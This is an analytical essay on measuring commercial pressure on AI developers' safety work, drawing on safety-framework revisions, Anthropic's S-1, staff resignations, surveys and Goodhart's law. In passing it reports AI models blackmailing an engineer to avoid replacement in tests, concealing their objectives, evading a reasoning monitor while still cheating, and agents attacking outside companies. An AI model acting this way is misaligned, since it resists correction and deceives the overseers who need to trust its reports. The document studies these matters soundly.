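| Google DeepMind | AI research sped up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate would cross a threshold | Research "substantially accelerating from historical rates" would cross it |
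| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that oversee risk | Mentions an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | "Will" update the safety case (its argument that a model is safe) | "May" update it if monitoring makes that necessary |

The change in the third row is probably the most significant, because an outsider could have shown that Google DeepMind had crossed a threshold of twice the earlier rate, but nobody can prove that an acceleration is "substantial". A reorganisation alone could explain the loss of the councils' names.

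xAI's timing also attracts suspicion. An earlier draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework of August 2025 had no such thresholds. xAI may have decided that they were badly designed, but it gave no reasons, and a company that drops a limit just after exceeding it needs to explain itself.

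Vaguer wording may reflect legal risk rather than commercial pressure. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That encourages companies to keep their promises, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may", regardless of revenue. SaferAI also cautions that a company can strengthen its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. Readers can't tell which of these explains a change without a change log that gives reasons.

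### Clauses that name competitors

Anthropic did explain its most important revision. Since 2023 the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 it published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI had added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

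| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors |
| What gives way | The level of safeguards that OpenAI requires for that risk | The promise to pause until safeguards are adequate |
| Conditions or replacement | OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival | Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals |
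| Main reason given | The rival has already raised the risk, so OpenAI's safeguards can do less to reduce it | If careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace |

Semafor reported Anthropic's trigger in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic also argued that a developer that falls behind can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It has kept to this reasoning since. On thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own initiative but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

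The idea was already in version 2.2, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Version 3 turned that exception into something close to the general rule. Someone relying on word counts could easily miss the exception in version 2.2 because it takes up so little text.

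A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards because of a competitor's conduct is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than a change of tone. It makes the competitor's conduct one of the grounds for a safety decision, which is part of the definition of commercial pressure. It also needs the approval of senior people, whereas lawyers can soften a document's tone while tidying it up. If, using invented rates, 50% of firms under pressure and 40% of other firms soften their tone in a revision, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and a softer tone raises an observer's estimate that a firm is under pressure from 50% to 56%. If 40% of firms under pressure and 15% of other firms add a clause on competitors, the ratio is about 2.7, and the clause raises the estimate from 50% to 73%.

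Even a developer with no investors might accept the argument that pausing alone could leave the world no safer if a less careful company overtook it, so the ratio isn't higher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. A company that publishes the clause is also more candid than one that would do the same thing without disclosing it, so a framework without one is little reassurance.

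SaferAI also found relative standards at Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matches a rival's dangerous abilities might not cross it. If every developer measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the next a reason to lower its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this, since standards can't fall below those of the least careful company, though that company's standards may be very low.

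These clauses permit a decision but don't show that anyone has made it. OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 under its framework's ordinary rules. It has promised to say publicly if it relies on the clause about competitors, and that statement would be far better evidence than the clause's wording.

### Scoring twelve frameworks against a checklist

SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against a checklist of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses, 50% on one it moderately addresses and 100% on one it addresses in an exemplary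 way. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment, so scoring requires a judgement about hedging that can't be made by counting words.

Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for setting out how they decide whether to release a model. The companies did badly on stating how much risk they will accept, and none expressed it as a combination of probability and severity. Only four scored 50% or more for a policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic was one of the four, but SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pause pledge.

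Risk culture is the area closest to self-censorship, and eight companies scored 10% or less on building it. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for describing how its engineers take account of risk in their daily work, for interviewing them about early warning signs, and for holding safety drills. xAI and Anthropic got 50%. On a separate criterion covering staff who speak up, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% for anonymous reporting channels. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would stop people raising safety concerns. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and OpenAI got 25% because it mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate.

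These scores are for documents. xAI earned part of its 50% for culture by saying that it might survey employees. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. Anthropic's 50% is based on mandatory information security training, which teaches staff to protect secrets and has little to do with whether they dare to oppose a launch. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that it discloses.

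Small differences in score mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so three such changes would more than close the one-point gap between the two highest scores. The reviewers also discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, which makes it hard to know how often independent scorers would agree. The checklist is more useful for tracking one company over time, because SaferAI keeps the criteria fixed and publishes its reason for each score.

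### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Unlike a safety framework, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was filed to offer shares to the public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* lists 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June, had 38 out of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at about 30% of the filing, but the filing has no figure for safety spending.

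Securities law would make the risk section long and cautious even at a company under no commercial pressure. Omitting a risk can lead to a lawsuit, while including an unnecessary warning does the company almost no harm. A US statute shields many corporate forecasts from lawsuits but doesn't cover initial public offerings, so lawyers surround every forward-looking statement with warnings. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who studies such offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

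The law is also why the filing treats disasters as business problems. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that this could lead to safety incidents, regulation and reputational damage and "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti objects that the filing covers the risks to shareholders but ignores the risks to everyone else. He compared it with his own register of 103 AI risks and found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. However, two of his examples of missing harms, a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content, did not involve Anthropic, so their absence from the filing is weak evidence about the company.

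Grim warnings are also a weak sign of independence from investors, because they seem to have done little to reduce demand for Anthropic's shares. By the fourth day of the company's sales tour, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*.

### How the filing describes extinction

thezvi, who read the S-1 closely, concluded that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) referred instead to repeated mentions. Both can be right if the mentions are short. At least two versions of the warning exist, since one passage has "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, has risks "to society".

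Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quotes most of the first passage. The passage attributes the worry to policymakers, regulators, researchers and people inside Anthropic, so the company reports the concern without quite endorsing it. It says AI systems "could" pose the risk if they are not developed with appropriate safeguards or are "misused, replicated, weaponised", but the passive wording leaves out who would do these things. The passage also gives no probability, although Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

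Anthropic is more direct about its own products in the summary of risk factors, where it warned that "our AI models may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" (quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The company also acknowledged that human oversight can fail under pressure to improve productivity, as Chakravorti notes. This acknowledgement comes close to describing the problem a safety team faces, and it is more informative than the tone of the extinction passage.

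Anthropic warned in the filing that its public statements about AI risk may be used against it in court. A company worried about this has a motive to be vague about extinction, whether or not it has a launch coming up.

### Seven drafts and the amendments

Anthropic's filing went through seven versions, up to and including the public one of 26 October, so outsiders can compare them even without an earlier annual report. *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), in the National Law Review, describes a method for comparing a company's first confidential draft with its public filing and looking for the kinds of change that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, usually request. It warns that some changes come from new business developments or management's own choices.

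*The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), written by a deal lawyer for The Legal 500, infers from edits to Anthropic's filing that the SEC made the company tone down its sales claims. For example, revenue per employee was first based on projected annual revenue and later on past revenue. The article also says that a claim of "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" was removed, but International Business Times quoted that phrase from the public filing. One of them is wrong, and a text search of the public version would show which.

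The drafts could support a better test of safety wording. Anthropic submitted the first draft on 1 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed its own agents' attacks on outside companies. Warnings about AI agents should have become more specific after these events. If they became vaguer, commercial pressure or legal advice could explain the change. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company some weeks after a review ends, and these would help distinguish the edits it requested from those Anthropic chose to make.

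Later amendments changed the numbers more visibly than the warnings. On 2 November Anthropic added third-quarter results and filled in a previously blank table of contractual obligations. The revised prospectus also contained blunt warnings about business risks, such as "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) quotes. The risk section had grown to 97 pages by the time Anthropic priced its shares, but reporters had counted the October section as either 93 or 94 pages, so an increase of three or four means little.

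### What investors and safety readers are told

A system card tends to sound more confident than an S-1, even if the same people wrote both, because the card explains why a company considers a model fit to release, while the S-1 protects the company if something goes wrong. Comparing them fairly means setting tone aside and checking, one subject at a time, whether the facts agree.

Anthropic told investors in a filing that its models had shown "behavior resembling blackmail" in tests. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had described a test in which the model was placed in a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of trials, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The two accounts don't conflict, but an investor who read only the filing would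 not know how often the model attempted blackmail or how artificial the test was.

The S-1 is unusually frank about the limits of testing. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The company also said that dangerous abilities might be discovered only after release. According to Mint, it admitted that its evidence on how fast AI is accelerating its own research comes largely from "lagging indicators". If a system card from the same period treated clean test results as conclusive, it would contradict the S-1, which would be much stronger evidence than any difference in tone.

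In a risk section, a company can use the word "may" for something that has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's shareholders pursue a claim that the company had presented misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk after it had occurred. A reader can list every danger that a filing introduces with "may" or "could" and look for past cases. Anthropic's general warning that its models may take harmful actions would fail this test by itself, because its agents had already attacked outside companies. But Anthropic also cited recent cybersecurity incidents, so the warning has to be read with the rest of the section.

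### From "very low" to "low"

Sometimes the wording changes because the facts have changed. Between two system cards published in 2026, the stated risk level rose from "very low" to "low". A line-by-line comparison would reveal this change, but a count of hedging words would not, because neither version contains a weaker verb.

Commercial pressure would normally push the rating down, because customers and regulators prefer "very low". The simplest explanation for the higher rating is that the newer model was more capable or that its assessors were less sure of their tests. If models are getting better at hiding their objectives, as Anthropic told investors, an honest assessor might raise the rating even when the test results look the same.

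Pressure could still have affected how far the rating rose. An assessor might have preferred "moderate", and managers might have settled on "low" as the highest rating that would not delay a release. A reader can't tell from the wording alone, because no company ties its risk tolerance to a stated probability of harm, according to SaferAI. The reader would also need to know what each rating means, which test results changed, and whether a higher rating would have changed what the company did. If both ratings allow the same release under the same safeguards, the company had little to lose by admitting the higher one. If the rating keeps rising while every model is still released on schedule, the pattern would look like normalisation of deviance.

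### Writing for the scorer

Lawyers can get around a count of hedging words by keeping a firm verb but weakening the condition. "We will pause if the risk is unacceptable" is worded as a binding commitment, but the company decides what is unacceptable. Similarly, xAI says it may shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Scorers using a checklist can catch this only if they ask who decides whether the condition is met and by what test.

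Communications staff can put an unqualified promise in a blog post, where reporters will quote it, and the qualified version in the safety framework, which few people read. The choice of document can matter a lot. OpenAI accepted more blame in one of its two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in than in the other. Anyone who scores a company's wording should therefore read everything it published on the subject that day.

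Companies already adapt their language to the software that reads it. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used the SEC's download records to estimate how many of a company's readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily. After Loughran and McDonald published their word list in 2011, these companies also used fewer of its negative words relative to words that only the older Harvard dictionary classed as negative. The effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance and weaker at those with a high risk of lawsuits. AI developers tend to need outside finance and face a high risk of lawsuits, so it is hard to predict how much they would adapt their language.

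AI developers also have the best tools for writing a framework that scores well. SaferAI has published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions for improvement, and a developer could give all of it to a language model and ask for a high-scoring framework. A framework that copied the best existing clause for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, even if the company changed nothing about what it does. That figure shows that better commitments are possible, but also that a company could earn much of the score by copying.

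Language models also make the measure of boilerplate less reliable, because a developer can use one to phrase the same empty sentence differently in every system card. A developer can just as easily use one to reword a whole safety framework, hiding the removal of one commitment among hundreds of harmless edits. A similarity score would then flag nearly every sentence, and someone would have to read both versions in full to find the missing commitment.

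## Departures, staff surveys and whistleblower reports

Comparing two versions of a safety framework can show that a company has weakened a promise, but seldom why. Employees may know the reason. They can describe unrecorded conversations and say whether they stopped asking for more testing time because they expected a refusal. Outsiders hear from employees mainly when they leave, answer a survey or report a concern.

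Each of these sources misses some people. Departures miss unhappy staff who stay. Surveys usually miss former staff, who may have had the strongest complaints. Whistleblower reports come from the few people willing to risk their careers, and leave out anyone who raised a problem quietly and saw a manager fix it.

### Comparing departure rates

departure rate = staff who left during the year / average number of staff during the year

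The departure rate for safety staff means little without the rate for other staff, because people in the technology industry change jobs often. Suppose 10 of a company's 50 safety staff and 150 of its 1,000 other staff leave in a year. The rates are 20% and 15%, and a reporter could truthfully write that safety staff were a third more likely to leave.

With only 50 safety staff, the 95% interval for their departure rate runs from about 11% to 33%. The 15% rate for other staff is well inside that range, so the gap alone doesn't show that safety staff are more likely to leave. If they were as likely to leave as their colleagues, ten or more would still leave in about one year in five. The interval would exclude 15% only if at least 13 left in a year. Even five years of data at the same rates would leave the gap close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

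Fast growth makes the departure rate harder to interpret. If the safety team grew from 40 to 60 during the year, its ten departures are 25% of the opening headcount and 17% of the closing one, so the company should say which it used. Growth also raises the share of staff who are in their first year. In the invented case below, every team loses 10% of its first-year staff and 25% of its longer-serving staff.

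| | Safety staff | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| In their first year | 10 | 600 |
| There longer | 40 | 400 |
| Leavers | 1 + 10 = 11 | 60 + 100 = 160 |
| Departure rate | 22% | 16% |

The safety team loses people faster only because the company has hired mostly in other departments, where more of the staff are therefore new. Comparing people who joined in the same year would remove the difference.

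### Shares, rival offers and silence

Pay affects when people leave AI companies. Staff receive part of their pay as shares that vest, meaning the shares become theirs after a set time. Someone who loses faith in the company in March may wait to leave until their shares vest in June, so a cluster of exits may reflect the vesting calendar more than conditions that month. Large holdings can also make it easier to leave once staff can sell them. NPR estimates that Anthropic's employees hold an average of about $44 million each, though the holdings are probably very unequal, and people with that much money can afford to retire or to act on their conscience. A wave of departures after a share offering would therefore be hard to interpret.

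Rival developers also compete for safety researchers. A researcher who moves to another company's safety team may think that company takes safety more seriously, or may have had a better offer. Recording where people go helps, because a move out of the industry at least rules out a rival's offer.

Some people leave without giving a reason because they have agreed not to criticise their employer. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Silence from people who left before then is almost no evidence that they were content, and the increase in criticism later in 2024 may partly reflect their new freedom to speak.

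Lists of public resignations have similar gaps. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* counts twelve departures with a public warning from 2021 to September 2026, ten from OpenAI (eight of them in 2024) and two from Anthropic. But in August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI, besides the two heads of its Superalignment team, and only one of the eight is on El Observador's list.

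The list leaves out people who gave no safety reason, such as OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and people the company dismissed. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, has said that a memo he wrote about poor security contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. The list includes Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's hardware and robotics work and left over its agreement with the Pentagon. Her objections concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, and she did not work on model testing.

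### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

News of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached more than 100 million people, but his departure would not have changed the departure rate for safety staff. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, so he belonged to the comparison group.

An Anthropic researcher who quit wrote that neither the company nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called their safety work inadequate for the pressure it was done under, but did not call it fake. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*,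 which relays a Wall Street Journal report. He had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is a prediction from someone who could feel the competition but whose job did not involve asking for more testing time. His account supports the view that commercial pressure exists but, if anything, counts slightly against the view that Anthropic's safety function had already given way to it.

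Coxon's sincerity is easier to establish. He left Anthropic after four months, and staff there have to stay six before any shares vest. He still held shares in OpenAI, but a wish to profit by damaging its rival is an unconvincing motive, because he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly and said he was leaving the industry.

Neither company commented immediately, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Two of its current researchers responded on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed with Coxon about the danger and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

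Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI systems partly because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. His post is arguably more useful for studying commercial pressure than Coxon's resignation, because Marks leads safety research, still has a job to lose and named the pressure directly. But he was explaining why companies build these systems at all, and he did not describe a decision in which his team was overruled for the sake of revenue.

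The two posts also suggest that senior safety researchers at Anthropic feel able to speak in public, although junior staff may not. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or as an attempt to market the company through fear before its share offering. The marketing explanation is hard to reconcile with his admission that his employer has no plan.

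### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*, writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take the care he thinks necessary.

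That sentence is better evidence of commercial pressure than Coxon's forecast because it connects the launch schedule to the quality of safety work and comes from someone who saw a dozen launches. However, Robinson mostly blamed culture. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing an "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and a lack of humility among people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. A laboratory with no investors could have the same faults. OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge, and Robinson wants it to borrow more from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which rely on several independent layers of protection.

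OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, pausing training or holding models back when necessary. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The pauses in August and September 2026 support the first part of this reply. The reply did not address whether the people who wrote the 12 reports had enough time.

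Robinson might be able to settle that question, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents him. For each launch, he could say when testers delivered their results, when the report was due, and which tests were still unfinished. The passages that reporters quoted do not include these dates or describe a manager refusing a request. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he also thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but the pace inside the company made that almost impossible. If other staff reached the same conclusion and kept quiet, OpenAI's records would show fewer objections than its employees had.

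A resignation statement shows that its author held a view strongly enough to leave and say so. It doesn't show how many colleagues agree, or whether the author saw the disputed decisions firsthand or heard about them. The most useful statements name a decision that others can investigate. Jan Leike's complaint that his Superalignment team was short of computing power led reporters to other people who knew about its refused requests. Two resignations from February 2026 are harder to follow up. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026) but gave no examples. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT and feared that the money would lead the company to abandon its promises about how the ads would work. She named a commercial motive and a specific decision,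 but one that concerned users' trust rather than dangerous capabilities.

Several resignations in one season can influence one another, so they are not independent evidence. Coxon urged other researchers to speak up, and Robinson wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". Robinson also cited the Hugging Face break-in. An observer who has already counted that accident against OpenAI should not count it again in full just because he mentions it.

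### What Boeing asked its staff

A survey can reach people who neither resign nor speak in public. Aviation employees have been asked directly about pressure, because some Boeing employees certify the company's aircraft on behalf of the regulator, the FAA. Like safety staff at an AI developer, they are supposed to judge the product independently, but the company that wants to sell it pays their salaries.

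In 2016, about two years before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing ran an internal survey about "undue pressure" while the aircraft was going through certification. Of the employees who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The public did not see these results until September 2020, well after the second crash, when the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published them in its final report on the aircraft. The committee had obtained the survey from a whistleblower.

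Because 29% of respondents feared the consequences of reporting pressure, a low number of reports is weak evidence that pressure is rare. The 39% figure for "potential" undue pressure needs more caution. The term can cover anything from a threat to an impatient email, and without results from other manufacturers nobody can say whether 39% was unusual.

Readers also need to know how many people answered. A result of 39% has a 95% interval of about 35% to 43% if 500 people answered, and about 27% to 53% if 50 did. These intervals account only for chance, and are reliable only if people who ignored the survey would have answered like those who took part.

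In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which prohibits supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with staff who certify aircraft for the FAA. Those staff must promptly report any interference to a designated office in the company, which must investigate and report to the FAA. Under the law, interference includes harassment, threats and duties that conflict with certification work. A rule against conflicting duties would be valuable at an AI company, where a manager could weaken a test by assigning the tester to product work in the week before a launch, without threatening anyone.

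The pressure continued despite this duty. An expert panel convened by the FAA reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised this work, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking used to decide whom to lay off first. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and also examined surveys. A questionnaire alone would probably not have revealed how the ranking worked.

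### A survey for AI developers

No leading AI developer appears to publish a survey of its safety staff about commercial pressure. Surveys of AI researchers in general are no substitute. A 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, covered researchers' views of the technology rather than of their employers, and found that the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.

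In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The signatures do not show how many employees disagreed, because some who did not sign may have feared the consequences or never seen the letter. Nor does a signature show that an employee lacked testing time, since someone with all the testing time they want could still support the policy.

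An equivalent of Boeing's survey should go to everyone in the safety function, including people who left in the previous year. It should ask about specific events, because questions like "Do you feel supported?" mostly measure morale. It could ask whether a manager had asked the person to shorten a test or soften a finding in the past year, and whether the person had decided not to make a safety request because they expected a refusal. Answers to the second question would help estimate how many safety needs never reach a request log. Some of the same questions should go to capability researchers, to show whether safety staff are under more pressure than their colleagues or everyone is overworked.

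Non-response is a serious problem in surveys of small teams. If a company invites 50 people, 30 answer and 12 report pressure, it can announce a result of 40%. The true share could be from 24%, if none of the other 20 had experienced pressure, to 64%, if all of them had. A confidence interval does not include this uncertainty, so the company should publish both the number invited and the number who answered.

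Small teams also make anonymity difficult. If only three people test for biological risks, their manager can probably guess who wrote what. An outside body should therefore hold the raw answers and publish nothing about very small groups. Developers would also have to commit to publication before they see the results, and keep the questions the same from year to year.

### More reports can be a good sign

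A whistleblower report is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company. The press uses "whistleblower" more loosely. The headline of Mills's interview with Coxon called him a whistleblower, although Coxon said he had seen no compromise on safety. A count based on headlines would therefore mix general warnings with allegations that someone could investigate.

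The number of reports depends on how many problems exist and what share of them staff report. Suppose staff notice 20 serious problems in one year and report 30% of them, making six reports. The company then sets up an anonymous channel and starts answering every report. The next year staff notice only 12 problems but report 75% of them, making nine reports. Reports have risen by half even though staff noticed 40% fewer problems.

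Evidence from other industries makes it hard to treat a high number of internal reports as a sign of misconduct. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used records from a large provider of reporting hotlines and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws for other reasons.

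Boeing's case is more ambiguous. After a panel blew out of one of its aircraft in flight in January 2024, the company urged staff to use its "Speak Up" reporting system and said that submissions had risen by more than 500% compared with 2023. It presented the increase as progress towards a culture without fear of retaliation. That may be right, but the accident had also given employees a reason to look again at faults they had previously tolerated. Employees had probably reported too little before the accident, and the increase does not show whether conditions were getting better or worse.

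An auditor would learn less from the total than from the share of reports that proved correct, how long staff waited for an answer and whether those who reported were still employed a year later. If staff stop using the internal channel and start going to regulators or reporters, they have probably lost confidence in it, although a new law that protects such disclosures could cause the same shift. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring first emailed executives, and the matter later became public through the press. A count of internal reports would include their warning only if the company treated an email to an executive as a report.

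### Settlements, selective surveys and transfers

A company can reduce public complaints by paying former employees to settle disputes confidentially, which keeps the complaints out of newspapers and court judgments. Companies settle for many reasons, including to save legal costs, so a settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. An auditor could still ask how many safety-related disputes ended in confidential settlements and whether the agreements allow the former employees to speak to regulators.

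A company can easily manipulate survey results by choosing whom to ask. If a company has 5,000 employees, 50 of them in safety, and 60% of the safety staff and 5% of everyone else report pressure to cut corners, the company-wide result is under 6%. The company can truthfully publish that figure without mentioning the 60%. It can also run the survey just after a long pause in training, when deadlines are far away, or publish only the questions that produced flattering answers.

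Transfers can distort the departure rate because it counts only people who leave the company and omits those who move from safety work to other teams. In the earlier example, 10 of 50 safety staff resigned. Suppose managers had moved six of them to product teams a few months before they left. The official safety rate would fall from 20% to about 8%, below the rate for other staff, even though the safety team had lost the same ten people. OpenAI's decision to move the remaining members of its Superalignment team to other research groups would not have appeared in a departure rate.

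Many transfers are harmless, and a safety researcher who joins a product team may improve the product. A better measure would count everyone who stops doing safety work, whether they resign, lose their job or move to another team. It would also attribute later resignations to the team the person worked on a year earlier.

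## How developers can game the indicators, and how figures can be checked

A developer can make its departure rate look better by moving safety staff to product teams before they resign. This is one case of a general problem that Charles Goodhart, a British economist, described in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control.

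### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, most of which can operate without any cheating.

A developer that tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the best score can get a good figure by luck. Suppose a developer has ten versions, each of which gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous prompts, and tries each version on 200 prompts. A typical version will fail about ten times, but the best of the ten will usually fail only five or six times, by chance. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the failure rate in the system card will be just under 3%, although the true rate is 5%. Testing the released version again on new prompts would correct the error.

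A measure can also fail when a company pushes it beyond the range in which it was reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads this reasoning can catch much of their cheating. In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model to avoid being flagged by such a monitor. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed it. So although a moderate fall in flagged reasoning may be good news, a fall to almost zero may mean that the monitor no longer detects cheating.

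Some indicators accompany careful testing without causing it, so a company can produce them without testing carefully. For example, thorough testing tends to make a system card longer because the testers have more to report, but a company can also tell its writers to double the card's length.

The last mechanism is deliberate manipulation. A company that has to publish how many days it spent testing a model can leave the finished model for ten days with no tester assigned and report them as ten days of testing. Checking the testers' timesheets might reveal this, but running a new set of prompts won't.

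### Injury rates and hospital queues

AI developers haven't published safety figures for long enough to show how much rewards would distort them, but employers and hospitals have a longer record.

Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999) questioned 98 workers in similar industrial jobs for *Under-reporting of Work-related Disorders in the Workplace*. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% had lost working time or needed lighter duties because of one. The researchers attributed part of the gap to managers' desire to report no injuries and to the company's safety incentives. Because this was a case study, it cannot show how much of the gap the incentives caused.

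The US Government Accountability Office (2012), in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs*, estimated that a quarter of American manufacturers ran such programmes. It found only two studies of whether the programmes affect injury reporting, and neither detected an effect. Several experts nevertheless thought that rewards for low injury rates discourage workers from reporting.

An accurate injury rate can still be misleading if it measures the wrong danger. In 2004, BP's refinery in Texas City had the lowest injury rate in its history, and the rate counted towards staff bonuses. The following March, an explosion there killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the low rate of personal injuries had been a misleading indicator of how well the refinery controlled its explosive materials. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a drop in everyday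 chatbot faults as evidence about catastrophic risk.

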